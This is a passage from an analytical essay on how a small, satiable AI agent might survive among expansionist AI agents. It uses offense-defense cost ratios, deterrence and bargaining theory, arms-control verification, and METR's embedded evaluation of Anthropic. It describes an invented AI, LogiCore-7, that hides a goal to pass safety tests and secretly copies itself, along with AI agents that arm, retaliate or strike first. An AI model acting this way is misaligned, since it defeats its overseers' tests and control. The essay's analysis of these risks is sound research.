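If AI agents went through the same process, a satiable agent would do best to arrive in the second period, since that period came too late to help the small states that had disappeared in the first. The process also doesn't always reach a second period. In ancient China, Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC, leaving no independent competitor to benefit from the lesson that conquest is unprofitable. Shiping Tang's history gives some reason to expect that the surviving agents will eventually leave one another alone,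 but many of them could be very large. To survive until then, a small agent would need a high *k* from the start, or the protection of someone who had one.

### Making an attack cost more than it gains

A small agent that can't stop an attack can sometimes deter it by threatening to retaliate. Suppose a rival values the archive's machines at $10 million and is certain to capture them if it spends $2 million. The archive system has a 90 percent chance of destroying $10 million worth of the rival's property in return. The rival should then expect to lose $11 million, the $2 million it spends plus $9 million in expected damage, to gain $10 million. A rival that cares only about the money stays away.

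Being small is an advantage here, because the archive system only needs to threaten its rival with losses greater than a few thousand machines are worth, rather than with ruin. If the rival wants the machines in working order, the archive system could also threaten to wreck them while the rival was capturing them. That threat would not deter a rival that wanted to get rid of the archive.

Retaliation works only if enough of the small agent's weapons survive the first strike and the agent can tell who attacked. Buterin points out that someone could release an engineered virus without being traced. The small agent must also be able to reach something the attacker values. A superintelligent attacker might first hide copies of itself and its factories underground or in space, so that it could recover even if it lost everything else.

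The threat also has to be believable. Once the archive is gone, destroying the rival's property won't bring it back, so an agent that cares only about its archive has no reason to carry out the threat. The agent could set its weapons to fire automatically, but then a false alarm might start the war the agent was trying to prevent.

Weapons of retaliation also bring back the security dilemma. Jervis gives the example of American nuclear missiles that were meant to deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe. Because they could strike the Soviet Union, they also threatened it. If the archive system can destroy $10 million worth of a peaceful neighbor's property, it gives the neighbor a reason to arm itself or strike first, which stronger locks would not do.

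### Many weak points against one attack

A defender has to protect its whole attack surface, which is every point where someone could attack it. After an Irish Republican Army bomb narrowly missed Margaret Thatcher in Brighton in 1984, the group warned that it needed to be lucky only once, while its targets would have to be lucky every time.

Suppose the archive has 1,000 points of entry and each independently withstands an attack 99.9 percent of the time. An attacker that tries them all will get in about 63 percent of the time. With ten points of entry, the figure is about 1 percent. This may give a satiable agent another advantage over an expansionist, which has far more to guard because it has factories and data centers in many places. The satiable agent can keep its system simple and cut connections it doesn't need.

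Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, ask whether AI systems that reliably follow their operators' intentions could defend civilization as a whole against an AI capable of taking over the world. Their "single domain theorem" is that if the attacker can win in one domain, and that win is enough for a takeover, all the other defenses are useless. An extremely deadly biological weapon might be enough, for instance.

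The theorem is close to true by definition, since it assumes a domain in which one victory decides everything. Whether such a domain exists is an open question. Barten and Martin rate the current balance as strongly offense-dominant in biology and moderately offense-dominant in computer security. They find physical defense too dependent on context to rate, and describe all these estimates as speculative. In biology, they are rating today's defenses while Buterin is describing ones that people could build, so their views don't directly contradict each other. Barten and Martin list faster pathogen detection and vaccines that spread from person to person among the possible countermeasures, but they are unsure whether the public would accept such vaccines.

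The law adds to the imbalance, because a hostile AI can break into servers, steal money and blackmail people, while a defensive AI belongs to someone who is liable for what it does. Barten and Martin compare several forms a defensive AI could take. As a private security company, it could protect its clients' computers but might have few legal options beyond them. As a police force, it could act only within its own territory and only after somebody had broken a law, so it could not stop a takeover by legal means. As an army or secret service, it would have more freedom abroad but would risk starting a war. However, a defender that obeys the law may have more money, public trust and help from the authorities.

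Barten and Martin's main answer is several imperfect layers of defense, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Some layers would protect particular domains, for example through automatic software repair, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and defenses against drones. Others would test AI systems before release and monitor them afterward. AI advisers would help people understand warnings and respond in time.

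If an attack has to pass four layers and each independently stops 70 percent of attacks, fewer than 1 percent get through. But if any attack that beats one layer also beats the others, 30 percent get through. Independence is hard to guarantee when every layer runs on similar software or relies on advice from the same AI. Adding layers in one domain also won't help if the attacker can win in another.

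Layers also give defenders more chances to notice an attack, which may shift the odds in their favor. The security specialist David Bianco argues that intruders have to get every step right, while defenders need to detect them only once. If an operation takes ten steps and each carries an independent 10 percent risk of discovery, the defenders will notice it about 65 percent of the time. Larger operations are usually harder to hide. Detection helps most against intruders that need time and several steps, and very little against a weapon that does its damage before anyone can react.

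Barten and Martin illustrate their approach with an invented AI, LogiCore-7, that manages logistics for a group of companies. It passes its safety tests despite a hidden goal of gaining more control over the network. After its release, it secretly copies itself onto other systems and breaks into the machinery of partner warehouses. A separate security team notices odd network traffic, and another monitoring system detects that LogiCore-7 is using too much computing power. Human operators then isolate its servers before it can do serious harm. The example shows how the layers of defense are supposed to work together, but not how often they would. Barten and Martin conclude that the overall balance remains uncertain.

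An archive with a few thousand machines could not run all these layers by itself. In the story, several organizations share their warnings and contain LogiCore-7 together. The archive system might get similar help, but its neighbors would need a reason to give it.

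## The case that agreements and motives decide the outcome

German armies overran Luxembourg in 1914 and 1940. Luxembourg couldn't stop a German army today either, but it doesn't expect an invasion. Germany no longer wants its territory, and the two countries are allies, with treaties that neither wants to give up.

Some people expect something similar among AI agents. They think the cost ratio *k* matters less than what strong agents want and what agents can credibly promise one another. The archive system might survive because a powerful neighbor likes it, because someone stronger protects it, or because its rivals would rather make a deal than fight.

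### A little goodwill from a strong agent

The argument from goodwill can start from the assumption that attack is very easy. If anyone with an advanced AI could design a plague at home, defenders would have to prepare for several plagues at once, and for weapons nobody has thought of yet. One proposal is to give up on spreading defenses widely and have a few governments control the dangerous technology and keep everyone else from acquiring it.

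Everyone else would then depend on the goodwill of those few. Optimists reply that in a world made rich by AI, providing for everyone would take such a small share of resources that it would be enough for a few rulers to care slightly. Inequality would be enormous, but a person who has plenty isn't harmed just because someone else owns a galaxy.

The archive's 5,000 machines would equal only 0.0005 percent of the holdings of an agent with a billion. How much the agent gives up by sparing them depends on how it values machines. If each doubling of its stock is worth the same to it, losing 5,000 machines out of a billion matters a thousand times less than losing 5,000 out of a million. As such an agent grows, even a faint liking for the archive will eventually outweigh the value of the machines. But an agent that values every machine equally gives up just as much by sparing 5,000 when it has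 a billion as when it has a million, so growth doesn't make it more willing to spare them.

Most rich people are probably closer to the first kind, so the argument is more convincing for human rulers. An AI with goals nobody intended might have no goodwill, and then being small wouldn't help the archive. Goodwill also has to belong to the agent that makes the decision. For example, the people who care about chimpanzees are mostly not the ones clearing the forest.

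Competition might also erode goodwill, as plex expects it to among selfish Minds. But when attack is easy, a ruler who cared about outsiders could protect them by threatening terrible damage if the other rulers tried to push them aside. The United States has far stronger conventional forces than North Korea but can't simply impose its will, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. In that case a low *k* would help the archive by making its patron dangerous to defy. But only a very devoted patron would risk its own destruction over a few thousand machines, and these standoffs become harder to keep stable as more parties acquire the weapons.

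The patron also might not want what the archive system wants. It could copy the documents onto a few slow disks and take the machines, believing that it was being kind.

### Living under someone else's protection

A protector might defend the archive out of self-interest, because it relies on the archive's answers or prefers a harmless neighbor to a dangerous one. If it already has large forces nearby, guarding a few thousand more machines may add little to its expenses. An attacker would then have to beat the protector, so the archive could stay safe with hardly any defenses of its own.

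The archive would still need some protection from its guard. A guard strong enough to keep everyone else out can usually seize the archive, and may insist that the archive give up any weapons that could prevent this.

Karl Mueller discusses how to make promises of restraint believable in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organization RAND. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behavior. That favors an archive giving its protector answers in yearly installments rather than all at the start, so that the protector has something to lose by seizing the archive. But installments won't keep the archive safe from a protector that learns to produce the same answers itself.

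### Why two agents should prefer a deal

Because fighting destroys resources, both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division a war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states ever fail to do this.

In his example, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

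More generally, let *p* be the chance that side A wins, and let *c*A and *c*B be the losses each side would suffer from fighting, win or lose, as fractions of the value of what they are fighting over. If neither side likes or dislikes risk, both prefer peace whenever a deal gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. This bargaining range is *c*A + *c*B wide, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

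The result holds only if the parties can divide what they want. Fearon thinks they usually can, if only by adding money or other issues to the deal. European princes used to buy and sell land, and the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. Mafia families have drawn lots for construction contracts to avoid fighting over them.

But the archive may not be able to survive on its share. Say it has $100 worth of machines, needs $60 worth to keep running, and has $20 worth of defenses. A rival that spends enough to beat those defenses is certain to take everything. If *k* is 1, the attack costs $20 and leaves the rival $80 ahead, so the rival won't accept less than $80 in a deal. The archive can then keep at most $20 worth of machines, less than the $60 worth it needs. If *k* is 4, the attack costs $80, and the archive can keep up to $80 worth. The two sides can avoid a war in both cases, but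 the archive survives only in the second. The terms of a deal depend on how a war would go, so *k* matters even if nobody fights.

An agent with a fixed need also violates another of Fearon's assumptions, that neither side likes to gamble. He compares a leader who likes to gamble to a compulsive gambler and suggests that few have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception. The archive system could have a sensible reason to gamble. If a fifth of the machines, worth $20, is useless to it, a 5 percent chance of keeping all of them is better than a guarantee of keeping that fifth.

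### Secrets

Fearon finds two main obstacles that can stop rational states from reaching a deal. The first is private information, together with a reason to lie about it.

If both players in the $100 game are sure they would win, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy both. Rational players with the same information should agree on the odds, so they can disagree like this only if at least one knows something the other doesn't. Telling each other what they know may not resolve the disagreement, because each gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is.

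Even an honest player may have to keep what it knows to itself. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, Japan's leaders knew far more about both armies than Russia's did. Russian leaders thought Japan wouldn't dare attack and refused to make serious concessions. Japan couldn't correct them just by saying its forces were good, and revealing its war plan would have made winning harder.

The archive system would have the same trouble with hidden copies. To convince a rival that destroying the main site is pointless, it might have to reveal where the copies are, and then the rival could destroy those too.

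Small states sometimes fight instead of negotiating. Fearon suggests that groups such as the Finns and the Chechens may fight losing wars against much larger powers to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. Such a reputation would be of little use to an archive that could not survive a defeat, unless it had other sites to protect.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

The second obstacle is that a side may have reason to break the deal later. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would each prefer even more to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise. Repeated dealings don't help as they do in ordinary trade, because a dead victim can't retaliate.

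How serious this is depends on the advantage of moving first. Let *p*f be A's chance of winning if A attacks first and *p*s its chance if B does. No peaceful division can hold if *p*f − *p*s is greater than *c*A + *c*B. In the $100 game, the costs add up to 40 percent of the stakes. If a player has a 65 percent chance of winning when going first and a 35 percent chance when going second, the difference is 30 percentage points, and any split that gives each player between $45 and $55 will hold. If the chances are 75 and 25 percent, the difference is 50 points and no split will hold.

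A low *k* doesn't always lead to war. Fearon finds that if attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the range of workable deals narrows but the promises remain believable. If new weapons make stalemate less likely and total victory or defeat more likely, states that mainly want to survive may even become more cautious.

Fearon considers surprise attacks of this kind less common than preventive wars, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

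A satiable agent next to a growing one could easily end up in this position. Suppose the archive system and its rival share an income of $100 a year, and both value each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's. Keeping the whole income forever is then worth $1,000 today. The archive system has a 50 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 10 percent chance from next year on, and war would cost it $50.

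Fighting now is worth $450 to the archive system. From next year on, the rival will offer just enough to deter an attack, and those payments will be worth $50 at that point. Even if the rival hands over the entire $100 this year, waiting is worth only $145, so the archive system attacks. Both sides would prefer to split the income evenly forever, which is worth $500 to each. The rival can't get that deal because nothing will make it keep paying half once it is stronger.

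*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's obstacles to states racing to build superintelligence. It treats broken commitments as the greater danger, since a state that expects a rival to become overwhelmingly strong has reason to act first. Mueller adds that a leader who wrongly thinks AI is about to make a rival unbeatable may attack for the same reason as one who is right.

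Powell (2006) argues that disputes over stakes nobody can divide, such as a throne, are also commitment problems rather than a third obstacle. Two claimants could avoid a war by holding a lottery, but the loser would have to honor the result.

Peace can also be expensive. *The Causes of War*, a university lecture outline, lists "costs of peace" among the reasons rational parties might fight. If staying safe requires $5 a year in guards, and a $40 war would end the need for them, an agent that looks only a few years ahead will keep paying the guards, but one that plans for centuries may prefer the war. An archive meant to run forever may therefore have a reason to fight. This gives both sides a reason to look for an agreement that lets them dismiss their guards, and each will want to check that the other has done so.

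### Telling defense from offense

Jervis's second variable is whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Checking is much easier if they do. A fortress can't be moved into a neighbor's territory, so a state that builds only fortresses shows that it isn't planning to invade.

Jervis combined this variable with the relative strength of attack to describe four possible worlds. The most dangerous is one where attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike, because peaceful states can neither protect themselves without alarming others nor recognize one another. If defense has the advantage but the weapons look alike, the dilemma is milder. If attack has the advantage but the weapons look different, an aggressor's purchases give some warning, though a peaceful state may still need offensive weapons. States are safest when defense has the advantage and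 the weapons look different.

Software doesn't fit well into the safer worlds, because tools for repairing networks can also help attack them. Ordinary computers are even more ambiguous, since a machine used to index documents could later be used to plan an attack.

In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. A technology falls into this zone when its civilian and military uses look nearly the same and it is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces. Inspectors have to look closely to tell the uses apart, and because the technology is so widespread, a close look also reveals a great deal unrelated to the inspection.

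Inspections could reveal more secrets under an AI agreement than under one on nuclear power. International inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft. Checking a general-purpose AI model might require access to its algorithms, its training data and the ways its owner uses it, all of which could help a rival.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognize too. Crewed warships need cabins and life support, but a self-steering cargo ship could carry missiles and still look like any other cargo ship. Fighters in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. With AI, a similar conversion might take hours instead of months, because much of the change is in software.

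Vaynman and Volpe think military and civilian AI could be made easier to tell apart. In the 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles were launched in similar ways. By the 1970s, the militaries had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos, while civilian agencies kept liquid-fueled rockets above ground to carry heavier loads. This made the two easy to tell apart, although nobody had chosen the difference for that purpose. Vaynman and Volpe propose creating such differences deliberately for AI. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies could require military AI to run on separate hardware and isolated networks, or to carry a digital watermark that inspectors could check. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to important markets.

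Markers like these help honest parties show which of their systems are military, but a cheater would have every reason to leave the marker off, so an unmarked system isn't necessarily harmless. Markers also wouldn't give the archive system a vote in the cartel, which would consist of its largest neighbors.

### What an inspector could check

If two archive systems each agreed to keep no more than 5,000 machines and not to train any tools for breaking into networks, they would need a different way to check each promise.

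Counting the chips in a declared data center is fairly straightforward, since an inspector who knows how much electricity the building draws can tell whether the number is plausible. Ruling out an undeclared data center is harder. Inspectors would have to track chips from the factory onward or search for large unexplained uses of power, and a small enough site might escape both.

Inspectors also can't tell what the chips are doing by counting them. They could examine machines at random. If 50 of the 5,000 were training a forbidden tool, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 64 percent of the time, and a sample of 300 about 95 percent. But the owner could pause the training during a visit, so inspectors would need records that the owner couldn't alter. They would also have to recognize forbidden training, and a program that learns to repair networks may look much like one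 that learns to attack them. Vaynman and Volpe point to research on technical methods that would reveal less during these checks, but they still expect the loss of secrecy to outweigh the benefits when inspectors examine a general-purpose model.

Plex objected that hiding how unbounded a system is takes fewer resources than detecting it, and that objection applies here too. Tang was reminded of a game in which the first few moves of a player who plans to betray the others could also be those of an innocent player.

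Plex is probably right about goals, since defensive accumulation can look just like expansion. Reading an agent's code might not show what it wants either, because nobody yet knows how to reliably identify an advanced AI system's goals from its inner workings. Formal verification can prove that a program meets a specification, but someone would first have to specify what it means to want nothing beyond one archive.

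Plex's claim is weaker for large physical things. To hide 5,000 extra machines, an agent needs a building, a power supply and a chip supplier that doesn't keep honest records. An agreement can limit these, and the archive system doesn't need to know what its neighbor wants if it can see that the neighbor has nothing to attack with.

Inspectors also don't have to catch every violation. If an agent gains *G* by cheating unnoticed and loses *P* when caught, it does better by keeping the agreement whenever the chance of getting caught exceeds *G*/(*G* + *P*). With a gain of $10 million and a penalty of $30 million, any chance above 25 percent is enough. But if one secret breakthrough would let the cheater take $10 billion from its neighbors, the same penalty deters it only if the chance of getting caught exceeds 99.7 percent. Plex's objection is therefore most serious where a small hidden advantage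 can decide the outcome. High walls would help too, because they reduce what a cheater can gain.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

AI companies have recently begun to allow limited inspection. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders would review it and publish their conclusions.

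Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes the terms. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data or details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

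The first large assessment took little labor. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, about half a year of one person's work. METR's staff conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power used for training, staff numbers, test results and AI use. Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work but didn't pay them. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

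In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that was supposed to give early warning.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the missing material, the company refused. In a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted that this "makes it hard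 for others to verify METR's work".

Vaynman and Volpe describe this difficulty, and it arose here even though the company had invited the inspectors. The half-year of labor mattered much less than the exposure of secrets. In separate work, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A list of those vulnerabilities is useful to Anthropic, but it would also be valuable to a rival.

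Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called embedded evaluators the key step in making commitments to slow AI development verifiable. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes and rejects this claim, arguing that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its government examiners. Such reviews also still depend on the company answering many questions honestly, so they would work poorly if the company were determined to deceive the reviewers.

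The criticism is strongest against treating METR as a regulator. But the arrangement has already let outsiders learn something they couldn't have learned otherwise, because the doubt about the early-warning threshold became public. The archive system could use a similar intermediary. It could show a trusted inspector where its hidden copies are and what its security tools do, and the inspector could tell the neighbors only that the copies exist and the tools are harmless. The neighbors would have to trust the inspector, and the archive system would have to worry about someone robbing or bribing the inspector. Two hostile agents may have trouble finding anyone they both trust that much.

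### Agents that won't keep a bargain

Bargains appeal to agents that lose something by fighting. Fearon mentions an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. In his model, such a state's loss from fighting, *c*A, is negative. If it enjoys the war at least as much as the other side suffers from it, the bargaining range disappears, however much the two sides know about each other.

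An agent with locust-like values has little use for peace, even if it doesn't enjoy war. It might sign an agreement while it was weak, since losing a war would slow its growth. Once it could grow faster by breaking the agreement, it would have no reason to keep it. Even if inspectors noticed the breach in time, the archive system would still need its own defenses, or an ally strong enough and willing to fight for it.

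## How much defense a small agent needs: simple models

How large those defenses must be depends on the cost ratio *k*, how much a rival can spend, what would make the rival attack, and whether adding attackers eventually stops helping the attack. The models below all take *k* as given, although researchers dispute whether anyone can measure it.

### A rival that attacks whenever it can win

The first model is an illustration made up here and comes from no published work. A satiable agent holds resources *B* and spends a share *d* of them on defense. An expansionist holds *E* and can commit a share *a* of that to an attack. Since the attacker has to spend *k* for each unit of defense, beating the satiable agent takes *kdB*. If the expansionist attacks whenever it can win, the satiable agent is safe only if *kdB* is at least *aE*. In other words:

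*d* ≥ *aE*/(*kB*)

Suppose the archive system has 5,000 machines and its expansionist neighbor has 50,000. The neighbor can commit a tenth of its machines, or 5,000. If *k* is 3, the archive system needs defenses worth 1,667 machines, a third of its total.

The archive system might manage that, but the neighbor keeps growing. If the neighbor grows continuously at 30 percent a year while the archive stays the same size, defense will take all of the archive's resources after 3.7 years. If *k* were ten times higher, at 30, the archive would start out spending only a thirtieth of its resources on defense, but it would still reach that point after 11.3 years, less than eight years later.

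The archive would fail sooner, because some of its machines have to look after documents. If that takes 3,000 machines, only 40 percent of its resources are left for defense. These run out after about seven months if *k* is 3 and a little over eight years if *k* is 30.

A one-time improvement in *k* multiplies the value of the archive's defenses, but a neighbor that keeps growing can eventually cancel the gain. To keep *d* steady, the archive system would have to grow as fast as its neighbor or keep raising *k* at the same rate. The neighbor's growth must end eventually, but perhaps not soon enough. If it stops at a million times the archive's size and can still commit a tenth of its resources to an attack, the archive needs a *k* of at least 100,000 to hold it off, even with its whole budget devoted to defense.

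### A rival that attacks only when it pays

A neighbor that simply wants more machines has no reason to use up 5,000 of them to capture 3,000. Let *v* be what each unit of the archive's resources is worth to the attacker, measured in the attacker's own resources. The whole archive is then worth *vB*, and taking it still uses up *kdB*. The attack doesn't pay if:

*d* ≥ *v*/*k*

The neighbor's size doesn't appear in this condition. If *v* is 1 and *k* is 3, the archive system again needs a third of its resources for defense, whether the neighbor has 50,000 machines or 50 billion. If *k* is 30, it needs a thirtieth, or 167 machines. A tenfold better ratio permanently cuts the resources needed for defense by a factor of ten.

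The threshold is *k* = *v*. Above it, the archive system needs only part of its resources for defense, but below it, attacking is worthwhile even if the system devotes all its resources to defense. *v* might be 0.5 if half the machines break during capture, or 2 if the archive stands beside a power plant that the neighbor badly wants. The archive also needs resources to run, which raises the threshold. If only 40 percent of its resources are available for defense and *v* is 1, *k* has to be at least 2.5.

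This calculation counts the defenses as part of the prize. If the fighting destroys them, the attacker gains only what is left, and the condition becomes *d* ≥ *v*/(*k* + *v*). With *v* at 1 and *k* at 3, the archive needs to spend a quarter of its resources on defense instead of a third. The required share is then always below one, because an agent that spends nearly everything on defense has almost nothing left to steal.

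Whether the archive system can stay small depends on how strong its defense is and on whether rivals weigh their losses before attacking. If rivals attack whenever they can win, any fixed *k* eventually fails against one that keeps growing. But a high enough *k* protects the archive indefinitely if they attack only when they would gain more than they lose.

### When the rival's size matters again

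An attacker that does count its losses may still become more dangerous as it grows, because *v* can grow too. If it wants only machines, each machine it loses is worth as much to it as each one it captures, however many it has. But if it wants something only the archive has, such as a unique set of documents, it may be willing to give up more machines for it as it becomes richer.

The rival may also want to take the archive to remove a danger. Suppose there is a chance *q* that the archive, or something built from it, will eventually destroy the rival. Taking the archive then saves the rival an expected *qE* on top of the *vB* it captures, and the condition becomes *d* ≥ *v*/*k* + *qE*/(*kB*). The second term has the same form as the first model, with *q* in place of *a*. If *q* is one in a million and the rival has five billion machines, removing the danger is worth 5,000 machines to it,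 as much as the archive itself. So the archive system has a reason to be visibly harmless as well as hard to capture.

Third, the attacker may be able to use one weapon against many targets. If a thousand archives run the same software, a single method of breaking in might capture them all, making the prize a thousand times larger. The archives may still be able to defend themselves, because they can also share the work of securing the software.

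There is also reason to doubt that competition produces agents that attack only when they benefit. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) studies small groups, such as the countries of one region. It finds that players with evolutionarily stable preferences reject some peaceful divisions that they would accept in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In a small group, a player can get ahead by leaving its rivals worse off, even if it loses something itself. The same might be true in a world with a handful of large AI agents.

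*War or peace?* describes another way war can start, in a model where individuals learn how to behave from repeated encounters. A small percentage of "dominators" can be enough to cause a war of all against all, because everyone else gradually starts to imitate them. The same model can also end in peace, depending on the initial conditions.

### Fights that the weaker side can win

So far the side with enough resources has always won. The economist Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, examined contests in which spending more only improves the odds. He began with a formula from Gordon Tullock's earlier work, which gives the chance of winning for a side that spends *x* against an opponent that spends *y*:

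*p* = *x*^*m*/(*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*)

The number *m* measures how decisive an advantage in spending is. Equal spending gives equal odds whatever *m* is. A side whose opponent spends ten times as much wins 24 percent of the time if *m* is 0.5, 9 percent if *m* is 1, and 1 percent if *m* is 2. As *m* grows without limit, the side that spends more becomes certain to win, as in the first model.

Hirshleifer mentions that one could also adjust for how effective each side's spending is. If each unit of the archive's defense counts as three (*k* = 3), its chances against a tenfold larger budget rise to 35, 23 and 8 percent.

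A low *m* therefore gives a small agent some chance against a large one, but also makes it harder for anyone to be safe. To have a 99 percent chance of surviving when *m* is 2, the archive's defenses, multiplied by *k*, must be worth about ten times what the attacker spends. When *m* is 1 they must be worth 99 times as much, and when *m* is 0.5, 9,801 times. An agent that hopes to last forever may face many attacks, and with a 24 percent chance of surviving each, it would probably not survive them all. If *p* is instead the share of the prize that a side keeps, an archive that needs 60 percent of its machines would not survive with 24 percent.

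An attacker looking for a profit wouldn't spend all it has on such a contest. Suppose *m* is 1, the archive is worth *V* to the attacker, and the archive's defenses, multiplied by *k*, are worth *Y*. The attacker does best by spending √(*VY*) − *Y*, because beyond that point the extra chance of winning is worth less than the extra spending. This amount falls to zero once *Y* reaches *V*, which is the earlier condition *d* ≥ *v*/*k*. If *Y* is only a quarter of *V*, the attacker spends just enough to have an even chance of winning. Its total wealth makes no difference as long as it can afford that much.

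The result changes if *m* is below one, because the attacker's first few units of spending then improve its odds by an unusually large amount. Some small raid is therefore always worthwhile, however strong the defenses are. The archive system might be safe from conquest for a long time while losing a few machines to raiders every year.

Hirshleifer's main point was that this formula has a strange consequence. A side that spends nothing loses everything to an opponent that spends a single dollar, so neither side can ever safely disarm. He proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between the two budgets instead of their ratio:

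*p* = 1/(1 + e^(*s*(*y* − *x*)))

Here *s* measures how much a given difference matters. A side that spends nothing still keeps part of the prize, which Hirshleifer thought realistic where the weak have places to hide, information is poor, or the victor gets tired and distracted. In one of his examples, *s* is 0.04 and both sides value the prize at 100. Neither gains by arming if the other doesn't, so they split the prize peacefully.

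In another example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66, and the second gives up without a fight and keeps 6.7 percent. The stronger side's spending depends on how much it values the prize, so a larger fortune wouldn't lead it to spend more. The archive would need to be able to run on what it managed to hide.

### When a world without a referee holds together

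Hirshleifer's later paper, *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), examines when a whole system of such agents can last. By anarchy he means a system in which participants seize and defend resources with no authority over them. Each divides its effort between using what it has and fighting over resources. He finds that this arrangement can last only if fighting has strongly diminishing returns (a low enough *m*) and every participant's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise the system may dissolve into disorder or give way to a more organized one, such as a hierarchy.

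The second condition matters especially to an agent with fixed needs. The archive could win most of its fights and still fail if the fighting left it with fewer than 3,000 machines to look after the documents.

In *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, Hausken (2006) says the mixture of fighting and production in Hirshleifer's model breaks down at a decisiveness (*m*) above one. But Hausken finds that the mixture stays stable at high values of *m* too when the model has groups whose members each decide how hard to fight and would like the others to do the fighting. That may describe tribes or coalitions better than AI agents. A system that directs all its own machines doesn't have to persuade them to fight, so Hirshleifer's stricter condition seems closer to the archive's situation.

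Having more competitors can also change the result. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) uses Hirshleifer's difference formula to model many players who build up power over time to win conflicts over resources. Closely matched players push one another to accumulate more, while those far ahead or far behind have less reason to. In a small society, this can keep power fairly equal. Past some population size, equality becomes unstable and power ends up with one player or a few.

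Papazyan's players all compete for the same resources, so the model doesn't show that an agent with no interest in winning them must disappear. But it suggests that many similar-sized expansionists may not stay similar in size, so the archive system should probably plan for a few very large neighbors.

### What peace costs two equal states

Even at peace, an agent can spend a large share of its resources on arms. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, calculate that share in a model of two identical states. Each state receives the same income every period and decides how much of it to spend on arms. Each then sees the other's arms and chooses whether to attack. If neither attacks, they divide the disputed issues between them and the game repeats. If they fight, the loser disappears, and the winner takes everything and never needs arms again.

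Their formula (which they write with the inverse of *k*) gives an attacker with arms *x* a chance of winning of *x*/(*x* + *ky*) against a defender with arms *y*. Peace holds if each state has enough arms to make attacking it worse than leaving it alone.

Suppose, for example, that each state cares half as much about each period as about the one before, and that the issues in dispute are worth a fifth of one state's income. Suppose also that a winner values the loser's income as much as its own, and that the lasting costs of war cancel its gains on the disputed issues. In the model, each state must then spend about 1 percent of its income on arms if *k* is 10, 4 percent if *k* is 3, and 13 percent if *k* is 1.5. If *k* is below about 1.3, no amount of arms keeps the peace.

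Up to this point, the model's results match the older view that easy attack makes everyone worse off. But once war is unavoidable, making attack even easier can raise the two states' combined welfare. Bressler and colleagues find that this welfare follows a U shape, highest when defense is very strong, lowest when neither attack nor defense has much of an advantage, and somewhat higher again when attack is very strong.

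One reason is that when attack is very strong, striking first matters more than having a slightly larger army, so states spend less on arms. Wars are also shorter. Bressler and colleagues treat a war as a series of operations, each of which may end in stalemate. A war takes 11 operations on average if *k* is 10, but 1.1 if *k* is 0.1. And after a decisive war, nobody has to keep an army ready for the next one.

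They compare this to Japan between 1467 and 1600, when hundreds of warlords fought one another because castles were hard to capture and armies were hard to keep together. Siege cannons and permanent armies eventually made conquest practical, and unification brought more than 250 years of peace and prosperity.

This doesn't help the archive system, because the gain in combined welfare comes from a war that eliminates one of the two states. If the states are identical, each has an even chance of surviving. A small agent fighting a large one would probably be eliminated, so it would gain nothing from the peace that followed. The rising cost of peace as *k* falls does apply to the archive.

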